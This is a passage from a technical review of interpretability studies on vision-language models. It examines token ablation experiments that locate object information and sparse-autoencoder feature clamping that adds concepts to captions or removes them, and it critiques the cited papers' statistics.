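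Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms to a handful of units. In one OpenCLIP encoder, the high-norm tokens appear after the feed-forward network of layer 6, where fewer than ten units are consistently very active on those patches. The researchers could move the high-norm tokens to any patch, or to an extra token outside the image, by copying each of these units' highest activation there and setting the unit to zero everywhere else. When they moved the tokens outside the image, the encoder still matched 71.3% of ImageNet photographs to the right class name, the same as before. Setting the units to zero everywhere reduced performance by about 20%.

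The encoder therefore depends on the high-norm tokens but not on their positions. However, it may not use them for image content. Jiang and colleagues note that a constant adjustment to the attention layers can serve the same function. Zeroing the tokens removes any constant they supply along with any information they hold, as it did in Parodi and colleagues' test of registers.

*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) reports that high-norm tokens carry image-dependent information. These tokens point in almost the same direction across images, but small differences between them can still distinguish the images. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 but differ in their second coordinate.

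### Replacing an object's tokens

Neo and colleagues ablated visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 to test whether information about an object is held at the object's position or in high-norm tokens. They used COCO photographs with fewer than four labelled objects, including one that covered 1,000 to 2,000 pixels and was the only object of its kind in the photograph. A further filter, discussed below, left 4,318 images. They replaced each ablated token, after the projector, with the average of all visual tokens from 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

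They replaced the tokens over the object, then also replaced one or two rings of neighbouring tokens. For comparison, they replaced random tokens and tokens whose norms were more than two standard deviations from the mean. They also asked whether the object was present and used integrated gradients, which estimate each token's contribution to an output, to pick the tokens that contributed most to the answer "Yes".

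The researchers measured the effect by checking whether a description still contained the object's name, whether the model still answered "Yes" when asked if the object was present, and whether it could still answer questions such as "What is on the bed?" for 100 hand-picked images. They repeated the tests on LLaVA-Phi, which is similar but uses a different language model. The table gives the percentage of initially correct responses that became wrong. The token counts are averages for LLaVA-1.5.

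| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5, description | LLaVA-1.5, yes/no | LLaVA-1.5, open question | LLaVA-Phi, description | LLaVA-Phi, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% | 47% | 28% |
| Object and one ring (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% | 83% | 86% |
| Object and two rings (60) | 77% | 64% | 92% | 90% | 95% |
| High-norm tokens (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% | 8% | 0% |
| Chosen by gradients (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% | 61% | 27% |
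| Random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |

Neo and colleagues labeled the columns in these results as decreases, and their discussion makes sense only if a higher percentage means a larger loss. But they wrote the opposite in the caption, that a lower percentage means a greater impact.

The tokens on and around the object clearly matter more than random ones. The comparison with the gradient-chosen tokens is less decisive for LLaVA-1.5, because the sample seems to have been small. Every percentage for its descriptions and yes/no answers matches a fraction with a denominator of 39, or 41 for random tokens, which suggests about 40 images rather than 4,318. The 72% would then be 28 of 39 images (95% confidence interval roughly 56% to 83%), and the 49% would be 19 of 39 (34% to 64%). The yes/no results for LLaVA-Phi fit a sample of 488, which is large enough that chance cannot explain the gap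 between 86% and 27%.

Many of the gradient-chosen tokens may also lie on the object. Their effect is therefore not evidence that the content is elsewhere.

Ablating the high-norm tokens had little effect. There were only about three per image, so the fairest comparison is with ablating five random tokens, which removed the object from none of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and 4% of LLaVA-Phi's. The results are evidence against the idea that these decoders rely mainly on high-norm tokens to name small objects. They don't show whether the encoder needs such tokens, because the ablation came after the encoder had finished, when other tokens could already have received information from the high-norm ones.

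### Why the neighbouring tokens matter

Two thirds of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions still named the object when only the tokens over it were replaced. Also replacing about 21 neighbouring tokens raised the share of descriptions that no longer named it from 33% to 72%. The number of tokens replaced cannot explain the increase, since replacing 40 random tokens had almost no effect.

The encoder's attention layers may have copied the object's content into nearby tokens. Some neighbouring patches may also contain part of the object, because COCO's outlines are coarse. Or the surroundings may help the decoder predict the missing object, as a saucer makes a cup more likely. Replacing only the ring and keeping the object's tokens would help distinguish these explanations, but Neo and colleagues did not report this test. If replacing the ring alone had little effect, the object's tokens would be enough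 without it, and the two groups would hold some of the same information.

The benefit of widening the area falls quickly. The second ring added only about 5 percentage points, and 23% of the descriptions still named the object. The model had failed to identify these objects when noise covered their pixels, so the surroundings alone were not enough. Some content from the object's pixels had probably moved more than two tokens away, unless the noise confused the model in some other way.

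The result can therefore be called "local" only if the word means the general area of the object. Replacing only the tokens inside the object's outline would miss much of the information the decoder can use.

### How the choice of images favours a local answer

Neo and colleagues kept an image only if the model identified the object in the original and failed when noise covered the object. This filter removes lucky guesses, but it also removes objects that the model can infer from the rest of the scene. A picture of a computer mouse beside a keyboard might be excluded for this reason. In such a picture, tokens far from the mouse would support the word "mouse", so replacing the tokens over the mouse would affect the model's answer less.

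The 72% therefore applies to objects that the model could not identify from their surroundings. These objects were also small and in simple scenes, and information about a large object might be held in many more places.

The filter doesn't guarantee a local result, so the experiment did test where the content was in the images that remained. Noise removes everything the encoder would have computed from the object's pixels, wherever it would have stored the results. If the encoder had moved all of the object's content to a distant token, the image would still have passed the filter, but replacing the tokens over the object would have had no effect.

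### Larger tests of object naming

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, repeated the ablation on 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO images, using LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and InternVL-3.5 8B. Their filter was similar, but they removed each object with an image-editing model that filled in the background instead of leaving a conspicuous patch of noise. They asked each model to list all the objects in the picture and counted how often the list included the target.

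| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Object without its outermost tokens | 55.3% | 65.5% | 81.9% |
| Whole object | 19.4% | 31.4% | 33.2% |
| Object and one ring | 11.3% | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| High-norm tokens | 59.5% | 65.0% | 83.4% |
| Random, 8% of all tokens | 56.6% | 63.9% | 83.1% |

Replacing the whole object removed about 8% of the tokens in the LLaVA models and a somewhat larger share in InternVL. This test supports the local hypothesis more strongly than the original test did, because the sample is much larger and InternVL has a different encoder and language model. Replacing the high-norm tokens again made almost no difference.

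The second row of the table shows how much the object's tokens duplicate each other's information. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, replacing the inner tokens lowered the score by less than three percentage points, while replacing the whole object lowered it by almost 39. The outermost tokens were therefore nearly enough for the model to name the object. The first drop may be small partly because small objects have few or no inner tokens to replace.

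InternVL also has a second copy of the object, because it receives both detailed tiles and a reduced version of the full picture. Replacing the object's tokens in the reduced picture lowered naming by 9.5 points, and replacing them in the tiles lowered it by 6.6. Replacing both sets lowered it by 50.1. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this synergy rather than redundancy, but one would expect the same naming results if either copy were nearly enough on its own.

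### What an object is and where it is

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shuffled all the visual tokens before they entered the language model. LLaVA-1.5 7B still named 62.4% of the objects, slightly more than with the tokens in order. The local result for naming is therefore about which vectors contain an object's identity, and the decoder can use those vectors wherever they appear in the sequence.

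The results were different for finding the object, which the researchers tested by asking for a bounding box, the smallest rectangle around the object, and scoring its overlap with the correct one. Shuffling all the tokens reduced LLaVA-1.5 7B's score from 35.3% to 1.9%. Shuffling only the tokens within the object left it at 35.3%, which suggests that the model boxes the area where object tokens appear and largely ignores their arrangement. InternVL fits this account less well, because shuffling within the object cut its score from 72.6% to 37.7%.

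Spatial relations depend even less on the object's own tokens. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 614 photographs of paired objects, such as a cup to the left of a bowl. They asked models to give each object's bounding box and to choose the relation between the two from four options. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, replacing the target object's tokens with an average vector lowered the score for locating it from 84.5% to 19.6%. Accuracy on the relation fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, about the same as when random tokens were replaced. Also replacing a ring of neighbouring tokens lowered it to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for replacing an equal number of random tokens.

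Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can judge a relation from the rough layout of a scene without knowing each object's exact outline. Their ablation may have left some of that layout in place, because the decoder still assigns a position to each replaced token, and a cluster of identical average vectors could reveal where the object was. The LLaVA models add little evidence for the conclusion because, before any ablation, the 7-billion-parameter version answered 24.8% of the relation questions correctly, which is no better than guessing among four options, and the 13-billion-parameter version answered only 40.2% correctly.

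### Left and right in the background

The background may also carry information about the layout. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave models images of three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one.

Suppose one picture shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and a second shows the same squares with red and blue swapped. The experimenter replaces the red square's vectors in the first picture with the red square's vectors from the second, then does the same for the blue square. Each colour stays where it was, but any left-right information in the vectors is now reversed. If the decoder relies on this information, it will answer "blue" when asked which square is to the left of the green one.

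In Qwen2-VL 7B, exchanging full-height strips of tokens, which include the background above and below each square, reliably changed the answer, but exchanging only the squares' tokens did not. The background thus appears to carry part of the information about order.

Qwen2-VL divides these pictures into 12 × 12 tokens, with 2 × 2 tokens for each square and four columns for each strip. Exchanging the squares therefore replaces only 8 tokens, while exchanging the strips replaces 96 of the 144. The result shows that exchanging the squares' tokens is not enough to reverse the order, but it doesn't show how much of the background is necessary. Exchanging the background alone would test whether it can reverse the answer without the squares.

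Cui and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict from a square's tokens whether it was the left, middle or right square. The classifiers gave background tokens the same label as the square in their column. This is weaker evidence that the background describes the squares, because a background token may only encode its own column. In Gemma-3 4B, the pattern is present before the first attention layer, because the encoder adds position information to every patch at the start.

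A separate ablation removed the encoder's information about the order of the squares. The researchers replaced each square's vectors with those from a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of a picture, and took the background vectors from an empty picture. Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, where guessing would give 33%. The encoder's information about order therefore matters, but the decoder can partly work out the order from the tokens' positions in the sequence.

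The results vary between models. The main tests used 100 pairs of pictures per setting and also covered Qwen2-VL 2B, Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma-3 4B and Pixtral 12B. In Gemma, swapping strips of the encoder's output didn't reverse the answer when the squares were in a column. In Qwen3-VL, the swap worked only from the first layer of the language model onwards, probably because Qwen3-VL also feeds features from inside the encoder into its early language layers. Pixtral's decoder seems to construct the order itself, but Cui and colleagues tested Pixtral on only 50 pairs per setting, and the model answered just 55% of the questions about squares correctly without an intervention.

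Such exchanges are possible because the experimenter controls the colours and positions in these pictures, but this also makes the scenes artificial. On COCO photographs, Cui and colleagues strengthened the directions their classifiers had learned, in all visual tokens at once. With the best strength chosen separately for each question, this corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL 2B's errors about spatial relations, compared with 13.1% for random directions. This suggests that the directions matter in ordinary photographs too. Because the change affected both objects and background, it does not show which of them held the information.

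### Restoring single tokens inside the encoder

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) challenge the local hypothesis most directly. In *Where To Look?*, they intervened inside the encoder using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In CLIP, they corrupted an image with noise, restored one token at one layer, and calculated the recovered fraction using CLIP's image–text similarity score instead of a word's probability.

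They then compared each token's effect with the overlap between its patch and the bounding box of the object named in the text. Over 100 samples, the correlation was 0.062. It was weak at every layer, rising slightly towards the last. For the text "the lady with the blue shirt", influential tokens were not necessarily within the lady's box.

The researchers extended the method to six larger models, using two kinds of corruption. One used the noise process of diffusion models, a type of image generator, and the other blurred the image. The table gives the correlations and their standard deviations across runs.

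| Model | Diffusion noise | Blur | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 ± 0.033 | 0.052 ± 0.004 | 10 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 ± 0.042 | 0.029 ± 0.010 | 10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 ± 0.017 | −0.022 ± 0.005 | 10 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 ± 0.033 | 0.046 ± 0.000 | 10 |
| InternVL-2 | 0.040 ± 0.022 | 0.012 ± 0.003 | 6 |
| SmolVLM | 0.001 | −0.002 | 1 |

The correlations are consistently low, but individual tokens can have large effects. In Qwen-2.5, the largest recovered fraction averaged 0.54 with diffusion noise, though the standard deviation of 0.38 makes this estimate very uncertain. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that influential tokens do not have to be on the object and that the models may use information spread across the image.

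Their measure of overlap makes some tokens look further from the target than they are. It is the intersection over union of a single patch $P$ and the object's box $B$. If the patch lies entirely inside the box, this reduces to

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P|}{|B|},$$

so a patch in the middle of a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. As an example of a mismatch, Kumar S and colleagues give a token with a recovered fraction of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049. That token could be completely inside the target. Other influential tokens had no overlap at all, and those are better evidence for their conclusion.

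### How both results can hold

Removing a group of tokens and restoring a single one can give very different impressions of the same network. Suppose, as an invented example, that an object covers 20 of an image's 196 patches. Restoring one of the object's tokens recovers 2% of the lost score on average, and restoring any other token recovers nothing on average. Individual effects vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The correlation between a token's effect and its being on the object is then

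$$r = \frac{0.02\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.02^2\,p(1-p)}} \approx 0.06, \qquad p = \frac{20}{196}.$$

In this example, the correlation between single tokens and their positions is 0.062, about the value that Kumar S and colleagues found in CLIP. Yet if the effects add up, restoring all 20 object tokens together would recover 40% of the lost score. A correlation of this size is therefore compatible with an object's tokens being important as a group, although the example does not prove that CLIP works this way.

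Tokens that duplicate each other add to the difference. Any one of them may be dispensable, as an object's inner tokens largely were in LLaVA-1.5, but removing all of them stops the model from naming the object.

The results also depend on when the intervention happens. A token restored early in the encoder has to pass through further attention layers in which every other token is still corrupted. Neo et al. and Schaumlöffel et al. replaced tokens after those layers, with only the language model left to run. Their results show which of the encoder's output tokens the language model uses, whereas the results of causal tracing in the encoder also depend on how the remaining encoder layers move content between tokens.

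Another difference is that CLIP's similarity score comes from a single summary vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA-1.5 writes its captions from the separate patch tokens. Jiang and colleagues note that high-norm tokens attract much of the summary vector's attention, so some of the influential tokens outside the target might be high-norm tokens, but Kumar S and colleagues did not report their tokens' norms. If this explanation is right, the same background token could strongly affect CLIP's score but hardly affect whether LLaVA-1.5 names a cup.

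The type of question can also change how much an object's tokens matter. Gupta and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL 3B on 500 questions for each of seven reasoning operations. They replaced the tokens in an object's box at each of the 36 language-model layers and recorded the largest fall in the log-probability of the correct answer at any layer. For object-selection questions that the model had answered correctly, the fall averaged 0.975, equivalent to cutting a probability to about 38% of its original value. For questions that filter objects by an attribute, it averaged only 0.214, equivalent to cutting a probability to 81%.

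A small drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that the visual information was spread out. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the whole image with grey or noise, the model kept 66.4% of its original accuracy on the filtering questions, so it could evidently answer many of them from their wording alone.

Encoders also differ in how distinct they keep an object's tokens. By Gupta and colleagues' measure, the tokens in an object's box were 4.2 times as separable in Qwen2.5-VL as in LLaVA-1.5 (0.106 against 0.025). Replacing an object's tokens in LLaVA-1.5 may therefore remove less information unique to the object.

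The evidence suggests that the information needed to name a small object is held in and around the object's tokens, and that many of those tokens duplicate each other. Information about left and right seems to be spread more widely, at least in the Qwen2-VL models. What happens inside the encoder is less certain because nobody has yet combined the two kinds of experiment. One could corrupt an image, restore all of the object's tokens together at successive layers of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, and check whether the caption names the object. At the first layer, this would amount to showing the object clearly against a corrupted background. If restoring the same tokens worked less well at later layers, the object's information would have moved elsewhere in between.

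## Can changing one feature of the encoder add a concept to a caption or remove it?

Replacing an object's visual tokens removes all the information in them, including details about the background or neighbouring objects. A narrower intervention keeps every token and changes only the part of the activations that represents one concept. Single units are seldom precise enough for this because most respond to several unrelated things, so researchers first have to find a direction in activation space that fits the concept better.

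### Why one unit responds to several concepts

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction across many units, so that each unit contributes to several concepts.

For an invented example, suppose a layer has only two units but represents three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_{\text{dog}} = (1, 0), \quad d_{\text{pencil}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_{\text{clock}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

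The next layer can read each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction and setting negative results to 0. A photograph of a dog then gives 1 for "dog" and 0 for the other two. If a dog and a pencil appear together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the result is 0.5 for both. If all three concepts appear, their vectors cancel and every result is 0, so superposition works only when few of the concepts are present at once.

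Ablating a single unit in such a layer can weaken the right concept and introduce a wrong one. On a photograph of a pencil, zeroing the second unit leaves (−0.5, 0), from which the next layer computes 0.25 for "pencil" and 0.25 for "clock". Subtracting the whole pencil direction would have removed "pencil" without introducing "clock".

### Rewriting an activation as a few features

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without being told what they are. It computes a long list of feature activities $a$ from an activation $v$ and then rebuilds the activation from them:

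$$a = \sigma\big(W_{1}^\top (v - b)\big), \qquad \hat v = b + \sum_k a_k d_k.$$

Here $W_1$ and $b$ are trained parameters, and $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and some versions also keep only the $K$ largest. Papers call the two steps the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, which are separate from those of the captioner. In the simplest version, training minimises

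$$\lVert v - \hat v \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k a_k.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, so each activation becomes a sum of a few features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of language models, treats the first step as detecting a concept and the second as generating it. On this view, $d_k$ is the natural direction to intervene along, because it is what the feature contributes to the activation.

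In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach and colleagues applied this method to the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5. To measure how narrowly a unit or feature responds, they averaged the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate it strongly. At layer 22, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best feature scored 0.83 in an autoencoder with as many features as the layer has units. People asked to choose the more focused of two sets of images agreed with the score 79% of the time.

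The scores probably exaggerate the difference between units and features. The original units in that layer all scored very close to 0.0135, whatever they responded to. A unit that is somewhat active on every image gives weight to every pair, so its score approaches the average similarity of two random photographs. A feature that is zero on most images avoids this, even if its strongest images are no more alike than the unit's.

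### Pencils, knives and laptops

For their steering experiments, Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on patch vectors from layer 22 of CLIP. Counting from zero, this is the second-to-last layer, which supplies LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens. They inserted the autoencoder between the encoder and the projector and left LLaVA itself unchanged. Then they picked a feature $k$, fixed its activity at a value $\alpha$ in all tokens and passed the rebuilt vectors on:

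$$v' = \hat v + (\alpha - a_k)\, d_k.$$

In one example, LLaVA was given a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. With no features clamped, the poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. One feature had been labelled "pencil" based on the images that activated it most. As this feature was clamped to higher values, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned only pencils. Clamping features for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows similarly changed the titles LLaVA invented for scientific articles.

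Clamping a concept's feature at negative values can remove the concept from LLaVA's description. In a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out as the knife feature became more negative, but it still described the board and the strawberries. In a second photograph, it first called a laptop a computer monitor and then left it out, but it still mentioned a pencil holder.

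These examples show that editing the encoder's output along one direction can change what the decoder writes, with the same prompt and decoder. A few chosen examples cannot show how often this works, so Pach and colleagues also ran a larger test. They asked LLaVA to say in one word what was in the picture, with and without a feature clamped at 100. They then used CLIP to measure how similar that word was to the 16 images that activated the feature most. The test covered 1,000 features on the white image and 10 features on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

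| Input | Similarity without clamping | Similarity with clamping | Gain as a share of the unclamped score | Gain as a share of the reference range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White image | 0.212 | 0.259 | 22% | 48% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.211 | 0.263 | 25% | 53% |

The average similarity between an ImageNet photograph and a class name is 0.185 for a random name and 0.283 for the correct one, and these two values set the reference range. On the white image, clamping raised the similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. This is an increase of 22% over the starting value, but it covers 48% of the reference range. Pach and colleagues give the improvement as 22% and relate it to the range, which makes the effect sound less than half as large as it was.

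The reference values are only rough limits, because they come from class names and single photographs rather than from features and their top images. The averages also don't show how many features worked. A similarity of 0.259 could mean that most features moved the answer partway toward the right word, or that some produced exactly the right word and others did nothing.

The results may also depend on which features were tested. The autoencoder is nested, so its first 4,096 features must reconstruct the activation on their own. Pach and colleagues tested the first 1,000 and the first 10, all from this inner group. These features may not be typical of the other 61,440. In a separate autoencoder trained on photographs of plants and animals, the groups added last contained the most specialised features.

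### What else a clamp changes

Feature activities are never negative in ordinary use, so clamping a feature at zero deletes it. Clamping it below zero also pushes the activation away from the concept. Suppose the knife feature has an activity of 8 in the tokens over a knife and 0 elsewhere. Clamping it at 0 subtracts $8d_k$ from the knife's tokens and leaves the others unchanged. Clamping it at −20 subtracts $28d_k$ from the knife's tokens and $20d_k$ from every other token, including those over the strawberries. If "knife" disappears from the caption only at −20, the encoder may also hold information about the knife in other features, and the large push may have overridden it.

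In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the influence of written words by setting features to zero. CLIP often misclassifies a photograph if someone writes the name of another object on it. The researchers zeroed the features that were more active on photographs with such writing, along with features that had similar directions. On three collections of these photographs, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. Zeroing can therefore remove much of a concept's influence, but the researchers zeroed 495 of 49,152 features rather than one, and they tested classification rather than captioning.

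A clamp at 100 may also be off-distribution, meaning higher than any photograph drives the feature. An experimenter could record the feature's highest activity over a large set of photographs and clamp the feature at that value. If the word still appeared in the caption, a natural level of the feature would be enough to produce it.

The autoencoder also changes the activations before anyone clamps anything. If $e = v - \hat v$ is the part it fails to reconstruct, the clamped activation is

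$$v' = v - e + (\alpha - a_k)\, d_k.$$

The decoder does not receive $e$ even when $\alpha$ equals the feature's natural activity. An autoencoder of the same design and width, trained on CLIP's summary vectors at the same layer, reproduced 76.6% of their variance. If the autoencoder for patch vectors was about as accurate, every clamped run was missing nearly a quarter of the patch vectors' variance.

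Pach and colleagues describe their baseline only as the model's original output, so it is unclear whether they used the proper control, an unedited pass through the autoencoder. Reconstruction error is unlikely to explain why a poem became about pencils, but it could contribute to a knife disappearing from a caption. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) measured how reconstruction alone affected accuracy for another CLIP autoencoder. Average accuracy fell from 57.5% to 56.6% on one group of classification tests and from 71.1% to 69.5% on another. Reconstruction may affect details in a caption more than it affects class labels.

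### Real features and random directions

Adding a large vector in any direction might make a decoder write something unusual, so a steering experiment also needs random directions as a control. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) includes this control in an experiment on two newer models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. The researchers gave each model a white image, added one feature's direction at every position in a middle layer of the encoder and asked the model to describe the element that the image highlighted.

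To check a description, they used an image generator to make pictures from it and measured how strongly those pictures activated the feature. For 1,000 features in Gemma 3, a picture made from the description activated the feature more than a random photograph did 69% of the time. The figure was 44% with random directions of the same length and 45% with the directions of other features, both slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The feature's own direction evidently mattered, and its effect persisted through the remaining encoder layers and the projector.

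But 69% is far from reliable. Showing the model the images that activate a feature most, with everything but the active patches hidden, gave better descriptions by this measure (74%). Steering avoided one error of that method, which often named an animal when the feature responded to the animal's surroundings. For one feature, the top images led to the description "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries.

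Given the white image without any intervention, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 described a bird in flight, although the two smaller versions correctly reported a blank white space. If the large model writes "bird" when a feature is clamped, the experimenter has to compare that caption with the one it writes for the same image without the clamping.

### Removing the word without changing the scene

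A successful removal should make the object disappear from the description without adding anything false. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Pach and colleagues' method on 100 COCO photographs and had a language model judge the new descriptions. They applied the method to all tokens, as in the original experiments, and then only to the tokens in the object's bounding box.

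They also tested their own method, VISTA, which trains the projector so that an autoencoder built for text can reconstruct the visual tokens. Inside the language model, VISTA removes a cat by subtracting the text feature for "cat" from the tokens in the cat's bounding box. The version in the table uses DINOv2 as its image encoder.

| Removal method | Word gone, nothing invented | Word gone, false details added | Word still present |
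|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues' method, all tokens | 11 | 84 | 5 |
| The same method, object's tokens only | 24 | 23 | 53 |
| VISTA, object's tokens only | 47 | 49 | 4 |
| VISTA's edit without its special training | 10 | 2 | 88 |

Clamping a feature in all tokens removed the word from 95 of the 100 descriptions, but 84 of them gained details that were not in the picture. Counting only the missing words would therefore overstate how well the method works. Limiting the edit to the object's tokens more than doubled the number of descriptions that lost the word without gaining false details, but left the word in place more than half the time. The unedited tokens may have held enough information to name the object.

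VISTA did better, but it still added false details about half the time. When it removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person with a red scarf sitting there instead. Kravets and colleagues suggest that subtraction leaves a gap, which the language model fills with something plausible. Replacing an object gives the model something to describe, and VISTA did this without false details in 59 cases. The result without special training shows that subtracting text features from visual tokens does not work in every model.

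### How many features work?

Joseph and colleagues measured steerability across thousands of features. They set each feature to 150 at all positions in the last layer of a smaller CLIP model and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Their score adds up the squared changes over the vocabulary. If a feature moves nearly all the probability to one word, the score is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over $n$ words, the score is about

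$$n \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}.$$

A feature counted as steerable if its score was above 0.10, which corresponds to spreading the probability over fewer than ten words. Of 12,000 features, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single word. Across the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features were steerable. One feature concentrated the probability on "dragon". Another, labelled "apache", spread it over words connected with helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

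The original units had a similar success rate, so the autoencoder's advantage is mainly that it has more features (49,152, compared with 768 units). In samples of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the units, the features could control about 550 of the 5,000 words and the units about 50.

This kind of steerability depends only on how strongly and narrowly a feature changes CLIP's output. A feature that promoted the unrelated words "carrot" and "organization" equally would pass. The test also involved no language decoder and took place in CLIP's last layer, whose output LLaVA-1.5 does not use. The 10% to 15% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many features can put a word into a caption.

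Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to captioning by using LLaVA's one-word answers. Following Pach and colleagues, they trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 22. CLIP-Dissect gave each feature the label whose similarity to a set of images best matched the feature's activity, and the interpretability score measured how close this match was. To score steerability, they gave LLaVA a white image, clamped the feature, and compared the answer with the label. They then divided the features into those above and below the average on each score.

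| | Steerability above average | Steerability below average |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability above average | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Interpretability below average | 25.0% | 36.3% |

The cut-offs are averages, so the 18.8% in the first cell are better than average on both scores, but not necessarily good in absolute terms. Different cut-offs could make this share much larger or smaller.

Among the more interpretable features, 49% had above-average steerability, compared with 41% of the less interpretable ones. If the two properties were unrelated, 17.0% of features would be above average on both, close to the actual 18.8%. A clear label is therefore a weak sign that clamping the feature will produce the labelled word. A feature can also score badly on steerability because CLIP-Dissect mislabelled it, for example by calling it "snake" when clamping it reliably produces "rope".

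### Concepts without a feature

The autoencoder may have no feature for a concept that someone wants to add to a caption. Kulkarni and colleagues counted how many concepts from several lists appeared as the label of at least one feature. The labels covered 1,153 of the 1,197 concepts in Broden, the collection used for Network Dissection. They covered 73% and 55% of two larger lists based on ImageNet, even though the autoencoder was trained on ImageNet images, and 28% of a list of 20,000 common English words.

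These figures probably overstate the gaps. Each feature gets only its best label, so "automobile" counts as missing if it always scores slightly below "car". Many common English words also don't describe anything a photograph could show. Even so, an autoencoder learns whatever helps it reconstruct its training data, so it may not learn a feature for a given concept.

To remedy this, Kulkarni and colleagues first delete the features with the lowest combined scores, keeping 30,000. Then they add new features for concepts that the user wants and the remaining features lack. They train the new features to restore the reconstruction accuracy lost through the deletions, to match CLIP's estimate of how strongly each concept is present, and to write the concept into the rebuilt activation so that a second pass through the autoencoder detects it again.

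Interpretability rose by an average of 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% across two versions of LLaVA and an image generator.

| Features | Average steerability on a white image |
|---|---|
| All original features | 0.203 |
| Deleted features | 0.162 |
| Kept features | 0.252 |
| New features | 0.219 |
| Kept and new features together | 0.250 |

The average rose mainly because it no longer included the worst features. The kept features already had high scores before the deletions, and the new ones slightly lowered the average. The method's real benefit is that it adds features for concepts that had none, and these are somewhat more steerable than the average original feature.

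### Building sparsity into the encoder

All these autoencoders are fitted to an already trained encoder. In Sparse CLIP, Qin and colleagues made the encoder's own output sparse. They trained CLIP as usual, except that they widened the final layer from 768 numbers to 55,296 and set negative values to zero. Fewer than 1% of the numbers are active for a typical image. Because the sparse vector is the encoder's output, an experimenter can change one entry without a reconstruction step, and setting an entry to zero deletes it without pushing in the opposite direction.

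Sparsity had little effect on accuracy. The sparse model averaged 75.6% on six classification benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. It was worse at matching COCO photographs with their captions, ranking the right caption first 59.9% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary CLIP. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several subjects. This focus could be a disadvantage for a captioner.

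They then trained a vision-language model on an even sparser version of the encoder, with Llama 3.1 8B as the decoder. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they zeroed the entries that responded most strongly to the name of the correct class and raised those for another class chosen at random. The model's answers moved away from the correct class and towards the new one. Changing more entries or boosting them more strongly increased the effect, but it also produced more abnormally long, corrupted answers. Raising one or two entries to 2.0 worked without much corruption.

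The researchers zeroed some entries and boosted others at the same time, so the test does not show how well zeroing works alone. The answers moved further from the correct class when the boost to the other class was stronger, so the new concept must have displaced the old one to some extent. Zeroing the entries without boosting any others would separate the two effects. The results also do not transfer directly to LLaVA-1.5, whose CLIP encoder has dense outputs.

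### Removing hallucinated objects

Removing a concept is most useful when the concept should not be in the caption at all. *NeuronEye* (2026) describes two methods, SAVE and SSL, that identify in advance the autoencoder features connected with hallucination and suppress the same set for every question. *NeuronEye*'s own method groups visual features into clusters, selects those that fit the question and activates them in particular patches. *Dr. No* (2026) uses features to control whether a model answers when the image does not support an answer.

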